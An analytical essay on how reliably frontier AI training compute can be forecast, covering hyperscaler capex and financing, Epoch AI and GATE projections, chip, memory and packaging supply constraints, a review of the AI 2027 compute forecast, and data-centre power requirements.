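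In August, Goldman Sachs said the analysts' consensus for 2027 was still "likely too conservative", and the spending figures support this. The hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. At the second-half rate, annual spending would be $938 billion. The consensus for 2027 was a little over $1 trillion, so if it covers the same companies, analysts expected spending to almost level off after two years of very fast growth.

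Past revisions are a weak basis for scaling the consensus up to correct for this. The five companies' revisions all come from a boom, and the usual revision was upward too, so the record gives almost no guidance on how far analysts would overshoot if spending fell. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices, as it did at Meta, and that part shouldn't be converted into chips at the old rate.

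As with CSET's chip count, an error in capex matters less when growth is fast, so capex estimates look more useful in a boom than they are. Training costs have been rising 3.5x a year. At that rate, underestimating spending by a factor of 2.8 shifts the forecast date of a given training run by about ten months. If spending grew only 1.4x a year, the same error would shift the date by three years.

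### Where the money comes from, and where it goes

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses. Meta went from a surplus to a shortfall within two quarters. In the first quarter of 2026 it had $12.4 billion left after capex. In the third quarter its operations brought in $32.8 billion and its capex was $34.9 billion, which left it $2.1 billion short (Meta, 2026).

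Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of that size for years. But if its quarterly capex doubled again and its operating cash flow stayed the same, the shortfall would be $37 billion a quarter, and those reserves would last less than seven months. Meta's cash flow will probably grow, and it can borrow. But its revenue was growing 26% a year while its capex was roughly doubling, so it would need more and more outside money to keep capex growing that fast.

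Investors have already been uneasy about rising capex. S&P Global (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell after the April announcement, even though its earnings beat expectations, because investors focused on the increase in capex. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its own plan in July. Neither company cut its spending in response, so a fall in the share price is at most an early sign of financing trouble.

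Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School quoted by Mint, thinks the worries are probably overblown. Anthropic and OpenAI, both customers of the hyperscalers, have fast-growing revenue, which shows that people will pay for AI. This is good evidence that the data centres have users today, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the developers have to keep raising money or increasing their revenue to pay for the capacity the hyperscalers are now building.

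Spending on training can also fall even if total spending doesn't. Epoch AI thinks a lasting shift like this is unlikely. It found that inference took about 60–80% of large developers' compute, and argues that developers have good reason to keep training and inference compute within the same order of magnitude. A better-trained model needs less computation for each answer, so a developer can trade one for the other. In Epoch AI's example, a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, cutting its total from 101 to 20.

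The argument still holds if training is a much less efficient use of compute. Suppose a developer had to increase training compute by five orders of magnitude to cut inference compute by one. Total compute would then be lowest with one unit of training for every five of inference, so training would still get a sixth of the total.

However, "training" here includes experiments as well as the final run, and the final run can shrink while the total grows, as probably happened with GPT-5. The trade-off also assumes that more training keeps improving models. Epoch AI describes a slump in which progress stalls and companies cut training to focus on running existing models cheaply. Capex might then fall only a little, and a forecast that assumes a fixed share of spending goes to training would miss most of the drop in training compute.

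### Can investment keep growing until 2030?

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the cost of training frontier models to keep growing 2–3x a year until the end of the decade. For the years to 2028, the forecast relies mainly on the existing plans of AI developers and chipmakers, who were already preparing the next generation of computing clusters. For later years, it relies on revenue. The largest developers were earning billions of dollars a year in 2025, and their revenue had been growing 2–3x a year. If that growth continued, they would earn hundreds of billions by 2030, enough to justify clusters that cost about $200 billion.

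The difference between 2x and 3x annual growth compounds to a large gap over five years. A hypothetical group of developers with $10 billion of revenue in 2025 would earn $320 billion in 2030 if revenue doubled every year and $2.4 trillion if it tripled. Epoch AI's conclusion requires only that revenue double each year, so it would still hold if growth fell somewhat short of tripling.

The case for a slowdown after about 2028 starts from the cost of the largest training systems. A 2026 system with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips costs roughly $25 billion, including buildings and networking, and this cost has been growing about 2.35x a year. On that trend, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which a very rich company might just be able to afford. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which even such a company could not afford unless AI had become far more profitable.

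Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how fast costs grow. Epoch AI found that the upfront cost of hardware for AI clusters had risen 1.9x a year. At that rate, a cost of $25 billion in 2026 would reach about $330 billion in 2030, less than half of what it would reach at 2.35x a year.

To compare the revenue each case requires, suppose a developer replaces its largest system every two years and must pay for it from revenue.

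| Training system | Cost | Yearly revenue needed for the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, costs growing 2.35x a year | $140 billion | $70 billion |
| 2030, Epoch AI's projection | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 2030, costs growing 2.35x a year | $770 billion | $385 billion |

These are minimum figures, since a developer also has to pay its staff and run its models for customers. For comparison, Meta's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $258 billion, and its annualized operating cash flow was $131 billion. A company with Meta's finances could just about pay for Epoch AI's system, but not for the $770 billion one, even if it spent all its revenue.

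AI developers' own spending is approaching the lower figures. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing 4x a year, and OpenAI's 3x. If Anthropic's growth continued, its spending would pass $100 billion a year in about eight months and $385 billion in about twenty. However, investors cannot cover the gap between spending and revenue indefinitely.

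The slowdown case depends on how much AI can earn. A product that is mildly useful to nearly everyone might bring in about $100 billion a year, as the most successful technology products have. That would pay for a $200 billion system every two years, but not for continued growth. To earn several times as much, AI would have to do a good deal of the work that people are now paid for. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put workers' pay worldwide at around $50 trillion a year, so $385 billion would be less than 1% of it.

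If spending stopped growing, training compute would keep rising only as fast as price-performance. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026. At that rate it would be 2,000 times higher in 2028 than in 2022. With flat spending and price-performance improving 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050:

years needed = ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6

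This date is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If spending still rose 10% a year, perhaps because more businesses gradually adopted AI, the same increase would take 17.6 years, until around 2046. Chip sellers might also have to accept lower profits once demand weakened. That could cut the cost of a training system by about 60% at most, which would bring the date forward by 2.7 years. And developers might train models for longer, since slower progress gives them less reason to wait for better chips.

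Other effects would make the slowdown worse. Chips improve because companies pay for research, and much of that money now comes from sales of AI chips. In GATE, hardware efficiency H grows at this rate:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (R&D spending)^λ

When φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a flat research budget buys less progress every year. Price-performance might then improve by less than 1.4x a year when training compute depended on it most. Spending could also fall sharply before levelling off, especially if heavily indebted AI companies went bankrupt.

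The two cases give similar figures for 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by then. In the slowdown case, a $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, and two more years of growth at 1.4x a year would bring that to roughly 10²⁹ as well. From the same starting point in 2030, however, five years of growth at 4x a year would lead to 190 times as much training compute as five years at 1.4x. A forecast for 2030 could therefore turn out right even if the forecaster was wrong about whether investment would last.

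Chip production alone would probably not stop growth in training compute before 2030. Existing trends could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by then, and continuing the current growth would require only about 10,000 times. But this holds only if companies keep investing at a similar pace, and nobody knows whether they will. The tenfold margin would not make up for a fall in investment, because manufacturers would make the extra chips only if customers ordered them.

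### Models in which investment responds to returns

All of these forecasts are built by assuming a path for spending and then checking whether it is plausible. The alternative is to use a model that calculates how much people invest from what they expect to earn.

In the simplest version, investors fund compute in proportion to a developer's revenue, so compute spending grows at the same rate as revenue. If the share of that spending used for the largest training run stays constant and price-performance improves 1.49x a year, training compute grows 4.5x a year when revenue grows 3x, 3x when revenue grows 2x, and 1.8x when revenue grows 1.2x. Anyone can check the revenue forecast each year and correct the compute forecast before the training runs happen. But investors often pay far ahead of revenue, as they are doing now, and can change their minds before revenue growth changes.

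Epoch AI describes the core of the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) as a feedback loop. Investment pays for compute, which developers use to train and run more capable AI systems. These systems take over some tasks that people do, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes into more compute.

The forecast assumes that AI takes over no new tasks until compute reaches a certain level, and that every tenfold increase after that automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do all of them. Compute here means "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms.

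In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output in each period between consumption, AI hardware, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. It also divides compute between training and inference. The model therefore calculates the size of the largest training run, along with capex and price-performance.

The result is far too high as a forecast of spending. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 31 times what analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026, after a year of rapid growth. The planner invests so much because full automation would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, which justifies enormous spending to reach it sooner.

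Epoch AI built optional additions to make the model more conservative. One, which assumes that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, barely changes investment in the first year. Another makes the planner uncertain whether automation will stall. When Potlogea and Ho combined the two and gave a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which would still be around $16 trillion.

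Potlogea and Ho are unsure why the gap with reality is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or know something that the model leaves out. They also take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference seems weak as a basis for forecasting compute, because real companies are limited by the profit they can keep and the money they can raise, while a planner who cares about everyone's consumption is not.

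GATE is also poorly suited to studying a collapse in investment because of how it handles uncertainty. The planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation. They are identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do every task, and the one that doesn't is always the true one. As compute grows, the planner rules out the pessimistic possibilities one by one. In the example with a 50% chance of stalling, its confidence in the true relationship jumps to 100% as soon as automation passes 30%. Investors in the model can therefore learn that they were too cautious, but never that they were too optimistic. To see how such a disappointment would affect training compute, a forecaster has to add the fall in investment by hand.

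## How reliable is a forecast that rests on chip supply?

Chip output should be easier to forecast than spending, at least for the next two or three years, because a chip factory takes years to build, while investors can change their minds within weeks.

The record so far is mixed. A detailed forecast from April 2025 came within about 10% of the AI compute that chip designers had sold by the end of that year. But several forecasts of the chip market from the same period or earlier now look too low by a factor of two or more.

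### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a manufacturer prints many copies of a processor. Taiwan's TSMC usually manufactures the most advanced processors, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's capacity to make them. TSMC cuts the wafer into individual processors, called logic dies, and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, and a cloud company installs them.

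| Stage | Timing | Estimated supply for chips made in 2025 | How fast it can expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | About 16 weeks before the chip ships | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | Three to five years for a new factory |
| HBM | At least 8 weeks before | $31.6 billion worth | New factories mostly arrive in 2027–2028 |
| CoWoS packaging | About 8 weeks before | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Roughly doubled during 2025 |
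| Installation | Weeks to months after | No published total | Depends on finished data centres |

The supply figures come from Epoch AI. The estimate for new logic factories comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of "weeks" by the end of that year. If installation takes three months, a chip enters use almost seven months after TSMC makes its logic die. A forecast for the next half-year therefore depends mostly on wafers that already exist, and a three-year forecast depends on factories under construction.

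Packaging capacity has grown fastest. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI, drawing on industry analysts, puts it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A forecaster who extrapolates this growth because it is well documented will overestimate compute if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the binding constraint.

### Which stage binds in late 2026

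Epoch AI estimated that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It inferred the number of chips from sales, used each chip's specifications to calculate the wafers, packaging and memory required, and divided the results by estimated supply. Few of these quantities are public, so the shares are approximate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC's expansion in 2025, and their share of logic at about 11%.

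When AI chips had a 12% share of output, makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment were using most of the other 88%, and AI chip designers could get more only by outbidding them. Without an increase in total output, AI chips that start with a share s can multiply their supply by at most 1/s, by taking all the rest. That is about eight times when s is 12%.

Most of that reserve has now gone in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which matters most because the main families of AI chips moved to it during 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At those shares, AI's supply could grow by factors of only about 1.7 and 1.2 by taking wafers from other customers. These shares aren't strictly comparable with the 12%, which also covers older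 processes.

Diverting wafers from smartphones to AI chips would add a modest amount of compute. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. That is roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents. At its latest growth rate of 2.6x a year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents during 2026. The diverted wafers would then add about 11% to the year's new compute, if memory and packaging were available for them.

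TSMC is building more capacity, but most of it comes late. On its October 2026 results call, TSMC said that its second Arizona factory would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and that a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan and a second factory in Japan would follow in 2028 (summarised in 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). Two other changes should help sooner. TSMC expects capacity for its newer 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027, which will draw some phone makers away from the 3-nanometre lines. It also plans to convert older lines to 3 nanometres, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

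Memory is probably the tightest stage of chip supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out and that the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, an undated product page, calls HBM the binding constraint for most of the chips it covers. In March, Chiam and colleagues ranked the supply of 3-nanometre wafers as at least as serious a constraint, but said that if more wafers became available, customers would soon be looking for more HBM.

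Packaging is the least likely of the three to be the bottleneck. Chiam and colleagues describe it as tight but easing, partly because companies other than TSMC can do some of the work. But Bajarin (2026) notes in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* that in July TSMC still considered packaging tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

When AI chip production depends on two scarce inputs, a forecast of chip output is more robust to an unexpected increase in one input than to an unexpected decrease. A new memory factory would add few AI chips if logic wafers soon ran short, but a production failure in either memory or logic wafers would cut output immediately.

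### The memory shortage as a supply shock

HBM is made from DRAM, the same kind of memory chip that phones and PCs use as main memory, but it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. That ratio is rising towards four with the generation introduced in 2026. As memory makers moved wafers to HBM, ordinary memory became scarce. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by around 90% in a single quarter at the start of 2026.

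High memory prices may discourage manufacturers from expanding HBM production. Buyers had agreed HBM prices in advance, while ordinary DRAM prices were free to rise. According to Chiam and colleagues, profit margins on ordinary memory have come close to those on HBM or passed them, so manufacturers have less reason to convert more production lines to HBM. AI chip buyers may have to offer more for HBM in the negotiations for 2027.

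Weaker sales of phones and PCs would release some memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, so the same wafers would yield only about 20–27% more HBM. A 10% fall, at the low end of what they expect, would allow around 8–11% more HBM, and memory makers have probably already planned for a fall of that size.

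Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its H200. A chip with 50% more memory and the same speed provides a third less computing power per gigabyte, so a forecaster can't assume that compute will grow at the same rate as HBM output. Extra memory helps run large models and may be worth the cost to a developer, but it doesn't add to the FLOP count.

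Higher memory prices have a fairly small direct effect on the price of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, and that total spending on components reached $52 billion in 2025. The market-research firm Omdia expected sales of AI data-centre chips to reach $207 billion that year, so components made up roughly a quarter of the selling price and memory about 16%. If sellers passed on the exact increase, a 50% rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would therefore raise the price of an AI chip by about 8%. A shortage of HBM would reduce compute mainly by limiting how many chips manufacturers could make.

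Matsuoka's paper has a much larger price effect. It is a scenario by one author, written with AI assistance, and its numbers follow from assumptions that he chose. He has the compute of frontier training runs growing 2.5x a year. If memory prices return to normal from 2028, the cost of each FLOP falls 25% a year, and if the shortage lasts to 2030, it falls 10%. From $1.5 billion in 2026, the cost of a frontier run in 2030 would then be:

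prices normalise: $1.5 billion × 2.5⁴ × 0.75⁴ ≈ $18 billion

shortage persists: $1.5 billion × 2.5⁴ × 0.90⁴ ≈ $38 billion

Training compute grows 39-fold in both cases because Matsuoka assumes that developers pay whatever it costs. A developer with a fixed budget of $18 billion would get a little less than half as much compute if the shortage persisted, which at his growth rate is a delay of about nine months.

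Memory alone can't easily explain a doubling of cost. If memory makes up 16% of a chip's selling price, the shortage would have to raise spending on memory per unit of compute to almost eight times what it would otherwise be. The scenario isn't impossible, because memory makes up a larger share at 2026 prices and sellers of scarce chips can raise their own margins, but it would take a much wider shortage than one of HBM.

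### Export controls move chips more than they remove them

Chinese companies were major buyers of HBM until the end of 2024. That December, Samsung shipped them an estimated seven million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, or 8% of global HBM sales for 2024. New US export controls then closed the market to them. American designers were increasing production, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all the HBM available.

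The controls therefore reduced what China could build without reducing the world's output of memory. This slightly helped forecasts of the largest training runs, which have mostly been American, but a forecast for a Chinese developer would have been badly wrong. The effect can also reverse quickly. When news came that Washington would license sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia hired Amkor to package chips for that market. Chips sold to China under such licences use memory that American buyers also want.

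Over a longer period, China may add its own supply. Matsuoka cites LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that uses domestic HBM, as evidence that the country can avoid the shortage. Its 40,960 processors have roughly 32 gigabytes of HBM each, about as much in total as 4,600 Nvidia B300s. This proves that a Chinese manufacturer can make HBM, but it is almost no evidence of whether it can make millions of stacks a year.

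### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research within a few years. The scenario required an estimate of how many chips would exist by then, which Dean (2025) derived from the supply chain in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

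One of the calculation's two factors is the computing power of each unit of chip area. Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Dean expected Rubin, its 2027 successor, to do 6 × 10¹⁵. A factor of about 2.4 in that sixfold gain would come from using more silicon, which leaves a factor of 2.5 from better silicon over three years, or roughly 1.35x a year.

The other factor is the area of chips produced. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Since both had grown about 2.5x in 2024, Dean thought they would do better than their plans and assumed 2x. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, and arrived at about 1.65x a year:

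growth in new computing power = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2x a year

Dean rounds this to 2.25x. His yearly table multiplies chip area, measured in H100-sized chips, by computing power per unit of area. The calculation for 2026 is 16 million × 1.64, or about 25 million H100-equivalents. For 2027 it is 25 million × 2.4, or 60 million, including a small extra gain from chips designed specifically to run models. Adding 60 million to a stock of 40 million gives the final 100 million.

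The table compares his forecast with Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold. The last two figures extend Epoch AI's 2025 estimate by assuming growth of 2.6x a year, the latest rate it has measured.

| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Based on Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | About 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 52, if growth continues |
| 2027 | 100 | 135, if growth continues |

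Chips sold are the right comparison, because Dean's stock figure is close to the running total of chips produced and doesn't allow for installation time. His figure for 2025 was about 10% below chips sold, an error of less than 0.05 orders of magnitude, but 12–50% above the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating. The two sources define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which also accounts for the precision of the arithmetic, and leaves out chips less than about a quarter as capable as an H100.

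The match is close partly because two errors cancelled out. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million, which was about 27% too high, and projected 2.1x growth, which was too low. The starting points may differ partly because the two sources include different older chips, but the difference in growth rates is harder to explain.

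If the stock did reach 52 million by the end of 2026, chip designers would need to sell 48 million more in 2027 to meet Dean's forecast of 100 million. That is 1.5 times the 32 million sold in 2026. Dean expected sales to grow 2.4x in 2027, so his forecast could still hold if growth fell somewhat short of that.

Dean was less accurate about where the constraints would appear. He thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced production capacity in 2023. Within a year of his forecast, Chiam and colleagues described a wafer shortage. Dean had compared AI's needs with the combined output of two generations of factories, without allowing for nearly all AI chips moving to the newer generation at the same time.

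He guesses that a wafer shortage will afterwards slow the growth of chip area from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. If that slowdown began in 2028, the stock at the end of 2030 would be about 660 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.2 billion. The forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.8, which is a fairly mild error for a three-year slowdown, partly because better chips keep adding compute even when the number of wafers hardly grows.

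Estimating the compute in a training run from the stock of chips takes more assumptions. Dean expected the leading developer to hold 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027 and to use about a fifth of its own compute for training runs. He calls his forecasts of chip production and ownership informed but uncertain, but his forecast of how the chips are used depends heavily on the events in *AI 2027*. Only the better-supported half of the calculation has been checked against outcomes so far.

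### Chip-market forecasts that proved too low

Commercial forecasts of the chip market are usually in dollars. In August 2025 Omdia raised its forecast for AI data-centre chips, predicting that the market would grow from $123 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2030. Its total covers graphics chips, other AI accelerators, some reprogrammable chips, and ordinary processors with AI hardware built in. It expected growth to average less than 7% a year from 2025 to 2030. Omdia thought smaller, specialised models and more efficient software were already slowing demand for computing power.

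Omdia forecasts that sales by all manufacturers will total $286 billion in 2030. In one quarter of early 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business earned $75.2 billion, or $301 billion at an annual rate. Nvidia's figure includes networking and complete systems, which Omdia leaves out, so its chips alone may have earned less than $286 billion at an annual rate. Omdia's forecast could still come true, but only if the market stops growing almost immediately or shrinks by 2030.

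Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, reviewed older forecasts by his own firm and others. The table combines some of them with Omdia's.

| Forecast | What it counts | Predicted | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI computing chips, including custom designs | $125 billion in 2027 | $720 or $770 billion in Bajarin's current model |
| August 2023 | The industry's CoWoS capacity | 25,000–30,000 wafers a month in 2025 | 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, per Epoch AI |
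| Late 2023 | All memory chips | About $130 billion in 2024 | $165 billion in actual sales |
| January 2024 | All semiconductors | $718 billion in 2025 | $795.6 billion in actual sales |
| 2024 | The two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND | $214 billion in 2026 | $550–570 billion in Bajarin's current model |
| Omdia, August 2025 | AI chips for data centres | $286 billion in 2030 | Nvidia's data-centre sales ran at $301 billion a year in early 2026 |

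Only two rows compare a prediction with reported sales, and in both, sales were less than 30% above the prediction. The largest apparent misses, like the revisions to capex estimates, are differences between an old forecast and a new one. Bajarin makes this distinction too, though he gives his model's 2027 figure as $720 billion in one place and $770 billion in another without explaining the difference. He also chose the forecasts to illustrate too little optimism, so they aren't a fair sample.

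The packaging forecast matters most for training compute because it is for a physical quantity. It was off by a factor of 2.2 to 3.0 (0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude) in little more than two years. Bajarin's own comparison gives a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 because he uses a later forecast of more than 80,000 wafers a month as the outcome. The packaging forecast also predicted that the packaging bottleneck would end by 2024.

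Physical limits on chip supply can ease quickly if customers are willing to pay and suppliers can expand within a year or two. TSMC planned to grow packaging capacity 1.6x a year based on the demand it expected, and capacity grew about 1.9x in 2025. A supply forecast therefore depends on an investment forecast, except where new capacity would take longer to build than the period being forecast. TSMC still seems reluctant to build for the highest demand it thinks possible. In October 2026 its management described demand for AI chips as far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), but TSMC's C.C. Wei called the company's planning for 2027 prudent. The company raised its 2026 sales forecast but left its capex for the year at $60–64 billion, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports.

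Forecast errors measured in dollars also overstate the errors in compute. Bajarin expects semiconductor revenue to rise about 260% between 2025 and 2028, with only 25–30% more chips sold and an average price nearly 185% higher. Part of the price increase pays for larger and faster chips, but part is due to scarcity.

### Why the largest runs can outgrow chip supply

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's chip output if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to install. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents are 11% of an operating stock of 16 million, or 14.5% of a stock of 12 million. Its share of all chips sold was about 9%. Some estimates would add a quarter to OpenAI's total by counting the chips Microsoft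 uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and adding xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and other work.

A company can also increase its compute by renting existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025, so this contract may have increased its compute by more than a quarter.

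If a developer's compute grows by a factor g a year and the world's by a factor w, the developer's share after t years is:

share = starting share × (g/w)^t

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. Their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. The result depends strongly on how fast the world's compute grows. At only 2.5x a year, they reach 80% in three years.

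If a memory shortage cut growth in the world's compute from 3x to 2x for one year, the two companies could still quadruple their compute by raising their share from 20% to 40%. Their training runs would show no sign of the shortage, but they would use up in one year room for growth that would otherwise have lasted almost two and a half. Other users would bear the whole shortfall. Gaining share this quickly would be expensive because those users would bid for the compute too, and long contracts would slow the change.

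A developer can also put more of its own chips into one run. The largest runs use about 2.5% of the world's capacity, roughly a fifth of what a developer with 12% has. If one developer could get 30% of the world's compute and put half of it into a single run (both limits are illustrative round numbers), that run would use 15%, six times the present share. On current trends the share has to double every year, so a sixfold increase would last a little over two and a half years.

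Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that continued growth of 4x a year would then require capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because developers would keep adding chips for years. But a shortage of memory or wafers, which would previously have affected mainly other users, would now reduce the largest training runs by the same proportion as everyone else's.

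## Can power, building time or local opposition overturn a forecast?

Chips can't train anything until they are in a finished building with electricity. A forecast based on chip supply can therefore be too high even if every chip factory meets its target. Power shortages, slow construction and local opposition mostly delay capacity, so their effect is best measured in months or years of delay.

### From training compute to megawatts

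The power that a training run needs follows from its compute:

power (watts) = training compute (FLOP) × watts per chip / (chip speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × duration (seconds))

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice, typically 30–40% in training. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, each H100 needs about 1,500 watts of data centre capacity. That is roughly twice the chip's own rating, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. If Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 100 days at 40% utilisation (both assumed for illustration):

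chips = 5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

power = 145,000 × 1,500 watts ≈ 217 megawatts

This figure is plausible. xAI's Colossus data centre had a capacity of about 150 megawatts (MW) with 100,000 chips and 300 MW with 200,000. The cluster that trained GPT-4 drew 22 MW.

Growth in power depends on growth in the same terms:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in duration)

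For recent years, EPRI's worked example divides compute growth of 4x a year by gains of 1.4x in efficiency and 1.26x in training duration, which gives power growth of 2.27x a year. Measured growth since 2018 was about 2.2x a year.

The forecast to 2030 assumes that training compute grows 4.2x a year (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x), energy efficiency improves 33–52% a year, and training runs get 10–20% longer each year. The lower efficiency figure averages two past trends, 26% for a broad set of graphics chips and 40% for nine leading AI chips. The higher figure adds a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which would double efficiency once, with the gain spread over five years. Training runs used to lengthen by 26–50% a year, but the forecast assumes slower growth because many now last more than 100 days and developers are afraid of falling behind competitors.

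EPRI and Epoch AI drew random values from these ranges many times. Their middle estimate was that power for the largest run grows 2.6x a year, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.2x and 2.9x. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1–2 gigawatts (GW) in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030.

The forecast does not model whether anyone can supply this much power. EPRI lists this as one of the forecast's limitations, and Epoch AI says it is not certain that such growth is feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The forecast also uses growth in training compute as an input, so it isn't independent evidence that training compute will grow.

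Assuming that training runs can't get much longer raises the power forecast, because developers would need more chips at once to reach the same total compute. But developers might accept smaller runs instead. EPRI acknowledges this and also extrapolates the historical growth of 2.2x a year, which gives the bottom of the range.

A run at the top of the range would need 16 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI find that AI data centres could have a little over 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so the run would take about a sixth of that capacity. That is more than OpenAI's estimated share of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

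If the trend required 16 GW for the largest training run of 2030 and developers could get only 4 GW, that run would use a quarter of the forecast compute. At the forecast growth rate of 4.2x a year, that is a delay of about a year. If power for the largest run then stopped growing, better chips and longer runs would still raise its compute 1.5x to 1.8x a year on EPRI's assumptions.

Developers can avoid some local power limits by spreading a training run over several sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. This helps when one utility can't supply enough power, but much less when the whole country is short of power or transformers.

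### Do longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. It estimated lead times for several levels of investment.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
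| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

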